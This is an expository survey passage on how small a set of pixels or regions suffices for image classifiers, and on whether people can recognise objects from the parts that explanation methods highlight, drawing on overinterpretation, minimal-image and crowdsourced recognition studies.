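In Sum-of-Parts, You and colleagues fixed the size of every group at a fifth of the picture. Other researchers let the size vary and search for the fewest pixels that keep the classifier's label. They often find that far less than a fifth is enough for the classifier, and that people can't make sense of those pixels.

### How backward selection finds a small set

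Carter and colleagues define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the model. They find it by backward selection, hiding the least important pixels first and then restoring the last ones they hid.

Suppose the beagle photograph has only four parts: a head, a flank, some grass and a fence. The threshold is 0.9, and the model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.99 for the whole photograph. Each row of the table shows the (invented) probability after hiding one more part.

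| Visible parts | Hide head | Hide flank | Hide grass | Hide fence | Part the search hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Fence |
| Head, flank, grass | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | Flank |
| Head, grass | 0.20 | – | 0.92 | – | Grass |

The head is the last part left. It gives 0.92 on its own, so it is a sufficient subset.

The search then sets the head aside and starts again with the other three parts, which together still give 0.94. The flank is the last part left. It gives only 0.58 alone, but restoring the grass raises the probability to 0.93, so the flank and the grass form a second subset. The fence alone gives 0.02, and the search stops. A person would recognise a dog from the head but might well say "sheep" on seeing white fur on a lawn, although the model gives "beagle" a slightly higher probability for the fur and grass than for the head.

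Hiding any single pixel of such a subset lowers the probability below the threshold, but a smaller subset may exist elsewhere in the picture. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete for a common type of network, so every known method needs an impractically long search in the worst case. Even roughly approximating the smallest size is intractable.

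Backward selection is slow too. It takes ten trials for four parts, but about four billion for the pixels of a 299 by 299 ImageNet picture. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the trials with gradients, which estimate in one calculation how much hiding each pixel would change the probability. This version, Batched Gradient SIS, also hides 100 pixels at a time, so it takes about 900 steps.

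The resulting subsets are always sufficient, because the method checks the final probability, but they can be larger than necessary. In the example, a search that hides two parts at a time would hide the fence and flank first, then the head and grass. It would then restore the head and grass together and report both, although the head alone is enough.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

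Carter and colleagues applied these searches to networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as "ship" and "bird". On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold at 0.99. The average subset covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network.

On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.9, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the picture on average. For a pizza, the subset lay mainly on the shape of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. The size ranged across classes from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound", a dog that looks much like a beagle.

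Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing that belongs to it. Deliberately misleading images can also produce confident but nonsensical predictions, but they require someone to alter pixels, whereas in overinterpretation the remaining pixels keep their original values.

Carter and colleagues tested whether four volunteers could recognise pictures from such subsets. They used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers chose among the ten classes, seeing first 5% of each picture's pixels, then 30%, then 50%. The pixels shown were always those that backward selection had kept longest.

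| Pixels visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Guessing would label 10% of the pictures correctly, and people label about 94% correctly when they see the whole picture. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour explains why people do slightly better than guessing when they see only 5% of the pixels, since blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

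Only four people took part, but the gap between them and the networks is very large. Part of the gap comes from the design, because the search chose the 5% of pixels that suited a network. A search for the smallest crops that people can recognise would choose different pixels. The volunteers also had no practice with pictures of this kind.

### Valid statistics of the benchmark

A network's confidence when shown 25 pixels could be a quirk of that network. To test this, Carter and colleagues kept only the pixels that backward selection had hidden last in each training and test picture (5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet) and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks from scratch on these pictures. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Original network" means one trained on whole pictures.

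| Network and dataset | Original network, whole pictures | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

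On CIFAR-10, networks that were never given more than 5% of a picture did about as well as ordinary ones. The paper also reports a minimal loss of accuracy on ImageNet, but the new ResNet50 lost more than 10 percentage points.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. The patterns also work on test pictures, which they wouldn't if the network had only memorised accidents of its training pictures. They compare the patterns to the rulers in a set of medical photographs. Dermatologists had placed a ruler beside spots they already suspected, so a classifier could detect cancer by detecting rulers. The ruler does predict the diagnosis in that collection, so a test set from the same source can't expose the problem.

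The selected pixels may be useful partly because of how they were selected. The search used the whole picture and the first network's answer, so the choice of pixels could reveal that answer, much as a Sum-of-Parts mask could reveal a label. Carter and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened. A ResNet20 reached 94.9% accuracy when trained on pixels selected with a ResNet18, compared with 92.5% when trained on whole pictures. It can hardly have learned more about a picture from a twentieth of the pixels than from all of them, so the selection more likely conveyed the stronger ResNet18's decisions. Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class instead of the true one to keep the true labels out, but the two are nearly always the same for these networks.

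Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on them still did far better than guessing, so pixels that no network selected still contain much of the information about the label. However, a random tenth of an ImageNet picture is almost 9,000 dots spread across the whole scene, and a person might well recognise a coarse version of the scene from them. The volunteers saw only CIFAR-10 pictures, and no random subsets.

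Subsets also transfer poorly between networks that learned from whole pictures. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the subsets selected for it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to classify CIFAR-10 images, and that the training data do not determine which of these patterns a network will use.

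### Ensembles and dropout

If networks rely on different pixels, averaging several of them should make the decision depend on more of the picture. Carter and colleagues averaged the logits of five ResNet18s and found that accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1% and the sufficient subsets grew.

Input dropout had a similar effect. It sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing, so a network can't depend on a few particular pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by one to three percentage points, but accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged versions of the pictures rose by five to six.

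Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because the volunteers recognised more when they saw more pixels. This argument is indirect, since nobody tried to name the object from the ensembles' subsets. The volunteers also failed on most pictures even with 30% of the pixels. Subset size is more informative about the networks' mistakes. Misclassified pictures had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about them, which would normally make the subsets larger.

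### Newer models

These network designs date from the mid-2010s. The 2021 paper includes one picture analysed with a vision transformer. The subset again looked like nonsense, but a single example is weak evidence about transformers in general.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports small sufficient sets of pixels across networks that differ in architecture, training and image resolution, so such sets are not limited to old designs. Its method, SEAMS, looks for pixels that preserve a chosen internal representation rather than the label, and different components of the representation depended on different pixels. A set that preserves a representation may be easier or harder for a person to recognise than one that preserves a label.

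Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, sometimes need no pixels. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes "mirage behavior", in which a model gives an answer that appears to be based on a picture although it received none. The model may instead rely on the wording of the question or on regularities in the dataset. In such cases the empty set of parts is enough for the model but of no use to a person.

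A mirage is harder to detect when the model does receive the picture, because one can't tell from the answer alone whether the picture affected it. *Mirage Probes* compares the answers with and without the picture, and tests whether the model's internal features predict the outcome of that comparison.

### Several minimal sets for one picture

The beagle image in the toy example had two separate sufficient subsets, one containing the head and the other containing the flank and the grass. An explanation that showed only the flank and the grass would make the model's decision look unreasonable, and one that showed only the head would hide that the model can reach the same classification without it.

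In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Vivswan Shitole and colleagues measured how often a few patches of a picture are enough for a VGG network. They used the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, each cut into 49 patches. Their search adds patches one at a time, keeps up to 15 promising combinations at each step, and stops when a combination restores 90% of the network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the pictures. When either of two standard heatmap methods chose the patches, ten were enough for only about half of the pictures.

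The paper is inconsistent about how many minimal sets a picture has. One table gives an average of about two sets that share no patch. In another, 79% of the pictures have exactly one set, which implies an average closer to 1.2. That figure falls to 59% if two sets may share one patch.

To show several sets at once, Shitole and colleagues draw a graph with up to three minimal sets at the top, chosen to have little overlap. Each set has copies below it, each missing one patch and labelled with the classifier's remaining confidence, so a viewer can see which patch matters most in each combination.

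A study with 60 students in three groups compared the graphs with heatmaps from two standard methods. Each student saw ten photographs, each with an explanation and two partly covered versions, and had to choose the version to which the network would give the higher confidence. Students with graphs answered 8.6 of the ten questions correctly on average, while the two heatmap groups averaged 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but they took longer.

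Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the minimal sets, without the copies below them, scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. To predict the network, people apparently need to see what happens when a set loses a patch, as well as the sufficient sets themselves. The students were predicting the network's behaviour and could see the full photographs, so their scores don't show whether anyone could recognise a goldfinch from one of the sets.

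### From the whole picture to a minimal set

Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) object in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* that minimal sets are often too sparse for people to judge a model by. A classifier has to give some label even to a blank image, so a nearly empty image may keep its label by default. In one of their examples, a classifier still assigned a message to a newsgroup about cars after a program had removed every word. Carter and colleagues' original method guards against this by returning no subset if the average input already reaches the threshold.

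Luss and Dhurandhar's method shows a sequence of pictures that begins with the original and keeps less each time. If *δ*ᵢ₋₁ is the last picture in the sequence, the next one is the *δ* that minimizes

*c* × *f*(*δ*) + *βᵢ* × ‖*δ*‖₁ + *η* × ‖*δ* − *δ*ᵢ₋₁‖²

where no pixel may be brighter than it was in *δ*ᵢ₋₁. The function *f* is high if another class overtakes the original one. The second term rewards removing pixels, and the third keeps the new picture close to the last. A viewer can therefore watch the evidence shrink without any new pixels appearing.

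Every picture in the sequence must also keep the original label. Backward selection has no such rule and continues after the probability has fallen below the threshold, because hiding more pixels sometimes raises it again. Luss and Dhurandhar regard a small set as a likely accident of the classifier if no such sequence connects it to the whole picture.

In a test of the sequences, 37 people with quantitative backgrounds saw explanations from two classifiers of handwritten digits, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%. For each digit, they saw one explanation from each classifier. They were told that one classifier had predicted, say, a 6 and the other a 5, and had to decide which had predicted the 6 or answer that they couldn't tell. With the sequences, 58.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with CEM-PP, a method that shows one minimal set.

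Both differences were statistically significant, but random guessing would be right half the time. Some of the advantage comes from letting participants decline to answer, which they did most often with LIME. The sequences also contained several pictures, while CEM-PP gave one. A single medium-sized set might have helped as much, but the study did not test this.

### Is sufficiency an artefact of the mask?

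A photograph with 95% of its pixels greyed out resembles nothing in a classifier's training data, so the classifier's answer may be arbitrary. A search through thousands of such pictures may simply find one that the classifier happens to label "beagle". If so, we learn from the subsets how networks respond to masks, but little about how they classify photographs.

The choice of fill matters here too. When Shitole and colleagues blurred the hidden patches instead of blackening them, a given number of visible patches was enough for the model in more pictures.

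Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by how the hidden pixels change. Baseline sufficiency requires the label to stay the same when the hidden pixels are set to fixed values, such as black. Probabilistic sufficiency requires it to stay the same with at least a chosen probability when they take random values. Robust sufficiency requires it to stay the same under every change to them up to a certain size. A set can pass one test and fail another. On handwritten digits, the sets found by backward selection passed the robust test in 98.1% of cases but kept the label in only 46.1% when the hidden pixels were turned black.

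One answer to the objection is to make masked pictures part of the training data. Carter and colleagues did this when they trained new networks on the subsets. Bassan and colleagues go further and train a network to choose its own sufficient set. Besides the label, it gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the pixels with at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the network processes each picture a second time with only those pixels intact. The objective is

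prediction error + *λ* × faithfulness error + *ξ* × size

The faithfulness error is high if the label changes in the second pass. The size is the sum of the numbers the network assigns to the pixels. Without the size term, the network could select the whole picture, which is always sufficient. The explanation is a set of pixels without individual contributions, so Bassan and colleagues don't have to assume that the evidence from different pixels can be summed.

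On ImageNet, with robust sufficiency, the selected sets averaged 0.46% of the picture. They passed the test for 80.9% of the pictures, and accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. The small size is less remarkable because the test allowed each pixel outside the set to change by at most 0.12, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the picture remained visible to the network.

On handwritten digits, the number of pixels selected depended heavily on what replaced the rest. The networks selected 23.7% of the pixels when the rest turned black, but only 0.65%, or about five pixels, when the rest took random values. A person could hardly read a digit from five pixels, yet the predicted label stayed the same in 99.1% of cases. The same network selects the pixels and classifies the image from them, so it may have learned a code in which certain positions stand for certain digits. Bassan and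 colleagues measured the size of the sets, the time needed to produce them and their sufficiency, none of which would reveal such a code.

*DD-CAM* (2026) sets features inside the network to zero instead of masking the picture. These features are the last convolutional layer's maps in convolutional networks, and the patches' features just before the final block in vision transformers. The paper argues that zero has a clear meaning for these features but not for pixels. The method looks for a set of features that keeps the label but would lose it if any one of them were removed.

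This avoids the problem of strange pictures but brings back the problem with class activation maps, because a patch's features at that stage already contain information from elsewhere in the picture. The model may still give the same label when it has only the features from the dog's ear, but the ear's pixels alone might not be enough.

None of these replies fully settles the matter. Retraining shows that masked pictures can contain usable information, but the retrained network is not the model whose decisions needed explaining.

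### Regions that experts mark and regions that matter to a classifier

Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of evidence directly in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, using labels that describe a photograph's composition, such as "diagonal" or "rule of thirds". For 1,327 pairs of photograph and label, three people with training in art or design marked the regions that explained why the label applied.

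Dadras and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise the labels and replaced various regions of each photograph with its mean value. The table shows how far the label's logit fell and what share of predictions dropped below the classifier's threshold. The last column gives the overlap with the experts' regions as a Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

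| Region replaced | Fall in logit | Predictions lost | Overlap with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' regions | 2.03 | 21% | 1.00 |
| Random regions of equal area | 0.38 | 3% | 0.28 |
| Regions predicted by a trained network | 2.80 | 28% | 0.60 |
| Best-fitting automatic segments | 1.31 | 14% | 0.67 |
| Segments chosen by a typical position for the label | 1.75 | 19% | 0.41 |
| Whole photograph | 4.08 | 76% | 0.41 |

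The experts' regions mattered far more to the classifier than random ones. Regions predicted by a trained network mattered even more, although they only partly matched the experts' regions. The best-fitting segments overlapped with the experts' regions more than segments chosen by position did, yet removing the best-fitting segments had less effect. Dadras and colleagues conclude that the regions people select and the regions that affect the classifier are "related but not interchangeable".

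Dadras and colleagues also asked seven recent vision-language models to choose the segments that explained each label. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached an overlap of 0.395. A simple rule based on typical positions reached 0.402 with the same candidates, and one expert compared with the other two reached 0.867. Because the models were given the label, the segments they chose may differ from the regions they would use to find the label themselves.

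Removing the experts' regions tests whether the classifier needs them. Only 21% of the predictions were lost without them, so in most cases the rest of the photograph was enough for the classifier. Testing whether the experts' regions are enough on their own would require keeping them and hiding everything else.

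## Can people name the object from the highlighted parts?

Dadras and colleagues hid the regions that experts had marked and measured how far the classifier's score fell. In a recognition test, people instead see only the highlighted regions and try to name the object. This is the most direct way to find out whether a set of parts is enough for a person to recognize the object.

Most recognition tests follow the same steps:

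1. An explanation method ranks the regions or pixels of a photograph by their importance for the label.
2. The researchers hide the whole photograph and uncover only the most important part, often 5% or 10% of the area.
3. A viewer names the object or picks a label.
4. If the answer is wrong, or the viewer doesn't know, the researchers uncover the next regions and ask again.

Researchers can report how much of the image is visible when a viewer first names the object correctly, or the share of viewers who are correct at each visible area. They can also plot that share against visible area and, as in the insertion test, report the area under the curve, which is larger if people recognise the object with less of the image visible. Some studies skip the gradual reveal and report accuracy at one fixed visible area.

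### Choices that change the result

A list of possible answers makes the task easier. With four labels, a viewer who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. Viewers can also rule out labels, since a patch of sand can't come from an office even if it is unclear what it does come from. Free naming avoids both problems, but then the researchers have to decide whether "dog" is an acceptable answer for a beagle.

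Müller, Thoß and colleagues saw the effect of exclusion in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, a study from Dresden. Participants read a label, such as "desert", then saw 5% of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, the wrong labels came from any of the five other classes. In the second, with 24 new participants, they came only from the most similar class, so a piece of desert could follow "wheat field" but not "lighthouse". The average error rate rose from about 9% to 10.5%, and the differences between explanation methods became clearer.

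People can name the object in almost any photograph if they see a large enough piece of it, so the natural control is to show them random regions of the same size. If viewers do equally well with random regions, the explanation method's choice of parts has not helped them.

The fill used for the hidden parts of an image affects people as well as networks. A black fill removes everything around the highlighted parts, while a blurred one keeps the rough colours and layout, which may be enough to tell a kitchen from a beach. A viewer who names the object in a blurred image may therefore have used the background as well as the highlighted parts.

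Time limits can also affect the score. If a new region appears every ten seconds, a viewer who needs twelve seconds to recognise the object from the first region will be scored as having needed two regions.

### The smallest crops that people recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) provide a human baseline for these tests in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of viewers failed to identify the object. Thousands of people took part, according to *Less than Meets the Eye*, a Weizmann Institute of Science news article about the research.

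Viewers' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reduced a smallest recognisable crop only a little further. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains how to compute this "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise the smallest recognisable crop and 20% recognise the next reduction, the gap is 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14, with a wide spread (±0.24), for the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same crops.

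Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes missing from the models of the time. The gap alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it measures only the fall in accuracy between the two crops. A model would have a gap of zero whether it recognised both crops or neither.

The choice of crops also favoured a large gap in people, because human errors determined where the search stopped. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for crops where networks fail. They found many pairs of regions that differed by a single row or column of pixels, where a network classified one region correctly and the other incorrectly. These regions were often larger than the average smallest crop that people can recognise. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* reports that,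 on crops selected using a network's errors, the network had a moderately high gap and people had a low one. The sharp fall therefore occurs mainly in the viewer, human or network, whose errors were used to select the crops.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp falls in accuracy when they defined the smallest recognisable crops for an algorithm. Some of this follows from the definition when a single network is either right or wrong, because its accuracy must drop from 1 to 0 where the search stops. But the share of people answering correctly could have fallen only from 51% to 49%, so an average fall of 71 percentage points is a real finding about human vision.

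*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a version of the search that works on networks. The search cuts four overlapping crops from a correctly classified picture, each with 75% of the picture's height and width, and enlarges them to the network's input size. It then cuts each crop that the network still classifies correctly into four smaller ones, and continues until the network fails. Each crop has about 56% of the area of the one it was cut from, so after five rounds a crop covers 5.6% of the picture. In the study's main experiments, which used sketches, the features that networks needed for reliable recognition spanned at most about 4% to 5% of the image.

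Unlike the parts in an explanation, a crop is a single connected piece, enlarged, with nothing black around it. But if recognition of parts falls off as steeply as recognition of crops, it is risky to fix the area shown. A Sum-of-Parts group always covers a fifth of the picture, and it might be easy to recognise with a few more patches. Testing groups of several sizes would show whether viewers who failed had needed only slightly more of the picture.

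### Regions for right and wrong labels

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, ran a small pilot study with seven everyday objects. For each object, they prepared one set of regions chosen by a person and one chosen by LIME, which fits a simple model to the responses of a network, in this case Inception v3. Four volunteers had labelled the photographs and marked the regions they considered most relevant. Schuessler and Weiß made paper cutouts of all the regions and smoothed the edges, so that ragged outlines would not reveal which ones came from the algorithm.

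They showed the results to 20 researchers from various disciplines, and 15 returned the questionnaire. Each participant saw one randomly selected set of regions per object and wrote down what the object was.

Participants identified the object 75.64% of the time when the regions explained a correct label and 18.52% of the time when they explained an incorrect one. Fifteen people and seven objects give 105 answers, and the percentages fit 59 correct out of 78 and 5 out of 27. These figures are easy to misread as a comparison of people with LIME because the abstract places them right after a sentence about explanations "generated either by a human or the LIME algorithm". Schuessler and Weiß report only significant results, and they report no difference in recognition between the two sources. With so few answers, a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

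The 18.52% also has two possible explanations. The regions may have been unreadable, or they may have clearly conveyed the wrong label. One volunteer mistook a bottle opener for a key and marked the regions that had suggested a key. A viewer who answered "key" would have understood the explanation but failed to identify the object. To separate these cases, a study has to score each answer twice, against the true label and against the label that the regions explain.

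The volunteers often circled several overlapping regions and said that their combination or arrangement had determined the label. Neither a set of regions nor a sum with one term per region can convey this.

### How soon people recognise the object

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, based a much larger test on the online game Peek-a-boom, in which one player uncovers small areas of a picture and another guesses the word it illustrates. They replaced the first player with an explanation method and had online workers guess.

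They used 300 photographs of food in 30 classes and 950 of animals in 95 classes. For each photograph, four methods ranked the pixels by their importance to a ResNet-50, and a random ranking served as a control. Three of the methods work from gradients, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the score:

- Plain gradients use these estimates as they are.
- SmoothGrad averages them over several noisy copies of the picture.
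- Guided backpropagation keeps only certain signals on the way back through the network, which brings out edges.

Grad-CAM, the fourth method, weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result, so it highlights broad connected areas.

Workers first saw 5% of the pixels. They chose from the correct label, several random wrong labels, and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the program uncovered more pixels. About 3,200 workers took part, and each combination of photograph and ranking received ten evaluations.

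The next table gives the area under the accuracy curve. The last two columns give results for the ResNet-50 instead of the workers. In one test, the model receives only the highest-ranked pixels, much as in the insertion test, so higher values are better. In the other, it receives the image without those pixels, much as in the deletion test, so lower values are better.

| Ranking | People, food | People, animals | Network with top pixels, food | Network without top pixels, food |
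|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

All four methods beat the random ranking, and Grad-CAM came first with both kinds of photograph. Lu and colleagues attribute its success to the connected regions it highlights. A connected tenth of a photograph can show a dog's face, whereas the same number of scattered pixels may show little more than a dotted outline.

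Keeping the top pixels also put Grad-CAM first for the network, and this measure ordered the methods most like people did overall. Removing the top pixels gave nearly the opposite result, with Grad-CAM worst for food, behind even the random ranking. Lu and colleagues suspect that removing many scattered pixels acts like adding noise, which can mislead a network even if those pixels contained little evidence. A researcher who relied on this deletion test would have rejected the method that helped people most. But with only five pixel rankings to compare, we can only roughly estimate how closely any one measure matches people's results.

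The list of labels probably made the absolute scores too high. A worker who had to choose between "dog" and a few random animals needed less evidence than one who had to name the breed, and wrong guesses carried little penalty because the program then uncovered more. The comparison between rankings is more reliable, because every ranking had the same advantages. It also needed few workers, since the five rankings for food came out in the same order with one answer per combination as with ten.

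In *Eye into AI*, Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran an online game in which 50 paid players freely typed guesses at the object in a photograph. The game used 39 photographs, each showing one clear object that the GoogLeNet network had labelled correctly. Players first saw a region covering about a tenth of the picture, and another region appeared every ten seconds, up to a total of four. They could guess as often as they liked and earned more points for early answers. Players who still couldn't name the object received its category as a hint, and then four possible answers.

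The game compared LIME, Grad-CAM and feature visualizations, which are synthetic images like those Wong and colleagues used. Each method had its own random control. LIME's showed randomly chosen regions. For Grad-CAM, Morrison and colleagues overlaid the heatmap of a different photograph, so the highlighted region had a typical Grad-CAM shape but was in the wrong location.

After the first region, 54% of players had named the object with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME. With the matching controls, the figures were 8% and 6%. Grad-CAM's control showed regions of a similar shape in arbitrary places, so the shape of the regions can't account for Grad-CAM's success in this game.

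LIME's advantage over the controls shrank as the visible area grew. When Morrison and colleagues compared results over all four regions, LIME no longer differed significantly from the borrowed Grad-CAM heatmaps. Four regions cover around 40% of the picture, and at that size their location matters less.

Only 20% of players named the object after seeing four feature visualizations, which are images that show what activates a network. One player complained that the visualizations for a strawberry looked like colourful paintings of animals. With randomly selected visualizations, one player in 50 (2%) named the object, but the difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

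These percentages are less precise than they look, because each player saw only one picture per condition. The 54% represents 27 players, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Players also had unlimited guesses, which helped them. In one example, a player looking at LIME's regions guessed a boat, a house and a school before guessing "train".

Morrison and colleagues used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so its label always matched the object. They say a future version should include photographs the network mislabelled and explicitly tell players to guess the network's label.

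### People and a network with the same regions

Müller and colleagues took the image regions that were supposed to explain a network's decisions and showed them to both people and the network. They chose 60 photographs from a large collection of scenes: 20 of objects (lighthouses and windmills), 20 of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They kept 5% of each photograph and covered the rest in black.

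The 5% came from four sources. Two were from an earlier study with 25 participants. "Gaze" regions are the places where people looked longest while classifying the photograph, and "drawing" regions are the places they outlined as most relevant. The other two sources were Grad-CAM and XRAI. Both explained the decisions of a ResNet-152, and XRAI did so by dividing the picture into segments and then ranking them.

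The table gives percentages of correct answers. People's results come from the harder second experiment, in which guessing would be right half the time. The network's answer counted as correct if the right class was among its top five out of 365.

| Source of the regions | People: objects | People: indoor | People: landscapes | Network: objects | Network: indoor | Network: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
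| Gaze | 96.0 | 93.8 | 87.1 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Drawing | 95.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| XRAI | 92.5 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Checking a given label is much easier than choosing among 365, so the scores for people and the network can't be compared, but the rankings of the sources can. Müller and colleagues conclude that the results for people and the network largely agree on the two explanation methods, with XRAI better for objects and Grad-CAM better for landscapes.

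The pictures suggest why people found some regions harder. Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, where the two differ. In offices, XRAI often highlighted the computer monitor, which looks like a dark square when the desk around it is hidden. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the dishes on the table, and XRAI tended to highlight table legs or chair seats.

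The network's results are only weak evidence that it agrees with people. With 20 photographs per type, Grad-CAM led for landscapes by three photographs to none, and XRAI led for objects by ten to six. The network failed on indoor scenes with every source, so there was no ranking to compare with people's. When Müller and colleagues uncovered more of the indoor scenes for the network, XRAI became the best source. With more than 30% visible, the correct class was among the network's top five about 90% of the time. People had found XRAI's regions the hardest for indoor scenes, but they saw only 5% of each photograph.

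For objects, people did equally well with regions taken from human gaze and from human drawings, but the network's accuracy was 80% with drawings and 35% with gaze. The two kinds of region cover much the same content. Müller and colleagues suspect that the form of the gaze regions lowered the network's accuracy, because they consist of many separate blobs with sharp edges. People seem to have ignored the blobs as long as they could see the relevant parts. In a sum over groups of patches, a group with scattered patches could therefore lose its score mainly because of its form, not the evidence in it.

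For objects, the regions people outlined also preserved the network's decision more often than either of its own explanations did, even though the people were not trying to explain the network.

### What a failure can mean

When viewers can't name the object, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The model used evidence that people can't recognise, as with the sparse CIFAR-10 pixels that Carter and colleagues showed to volunteers.
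- The explanation method misreported which regions the model used.
- The display removed context that people need, even though the regions themselves were relevant.

Müller and colleagues write that when people and a network seem to use different regions, the network may be using unsuitable regions, the method may be wrongly identifying the regions the network uses, or people may be wrong about which regions matter.

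*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) supports the last possibility. Workers ranked the segments of 300 ImageNet photographs by importance for the label, and other workers then tried to name the object as the segments appeared one by one. They sometimes recognised it sooner when the segments appeared in a network's order than in the first workers' order. For a photograph of women in kimonos, people had selected the garment, while the networks also selected faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use more context than they realise. Regions chosen by people are therefore a useful comparison, but they are not always the ones that best help a viewer name the object.

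Researchers can start to separate the three reasons for a failure by giving the masked picture to the network. If the network still gives the same label, the regions are sufficient for the model, and the problem lies with the evidence or the display. If the label changes, the method may have chosen the wrong regions. But the black fill may also have caused the change, as probably happened with the gaze regions, so a different fill is worth trying.

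It also helps to compare the highlighted regions with a second set of the same area. In the Dresden study, the network kept the right class among its top five for 16 of the 20 object photographs when given the drawings, and for six when given Grad-CAM's regions. Such photographs evidently contain better evidence for the network than Grad-CAM selected, but this comparison doesn't show whether the network relied on that evidence when it was given the whole photograph.

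Misreporting is much less of a concern for Sum-of-Parts, because the backbone scores exactly the patches in the group. If people can't recognise a beagle from those patches, the cause must be the evidence in them or the lack of context.

Restoring the surroundings can show whether viewers lacked context. Suppose the highlighted part of an office picture is a monitor, which looks like a dark square on its own. Viewers can't name the scene from the square, but they answer "office" once they see the desk around it. The desk might have been enough without the monitor, so the experiment needs a third picture that shows the desk with the monitor hidden. If viewers can't name the scene from that picture, the monitor was useful evidence that needed its context. If they still answer "office", they may not have used the monitor at all.

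Two further controls test whether the task was possible. Viewers should be able to name the object in the whole photograph, which rules out failures caused by an unfamiliar bird or dish. They should also be able to name it from regions that other people chose, with the same total area and fill. Viewers in the Dresden study did well with such regions, so a 5% view on black was not too small in general. None of these controls was complete for the indoor scenes, where the network failed with 5% of the image and people never saw more than that. People's difficulty with XRAI's regions could therefore come from the network's evidence or from the missing context.

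### What a success leaves open

If a viewer can name the object, the visible regions contain enough information for a person, but this is little evidence of what the model did with them. The drawings in the Dresden study were among the easiest regions for people, although nobody had used the network to make them. An explanation method that only outlined the main object would do very well in a recognition test, whatever the network had used.

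Comparing against random regions doesn't guard against this, because an outline of the object would beat them too. A stricter control would be a heatmap from a network with random weights. If viewers recognised the object equally well from that heatmap, their success would not depend on what the trained network had learned. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which gradient-based heatmaps changed little when random weights replaced the trained ones. None of the four recognition studies included the random-weight control.

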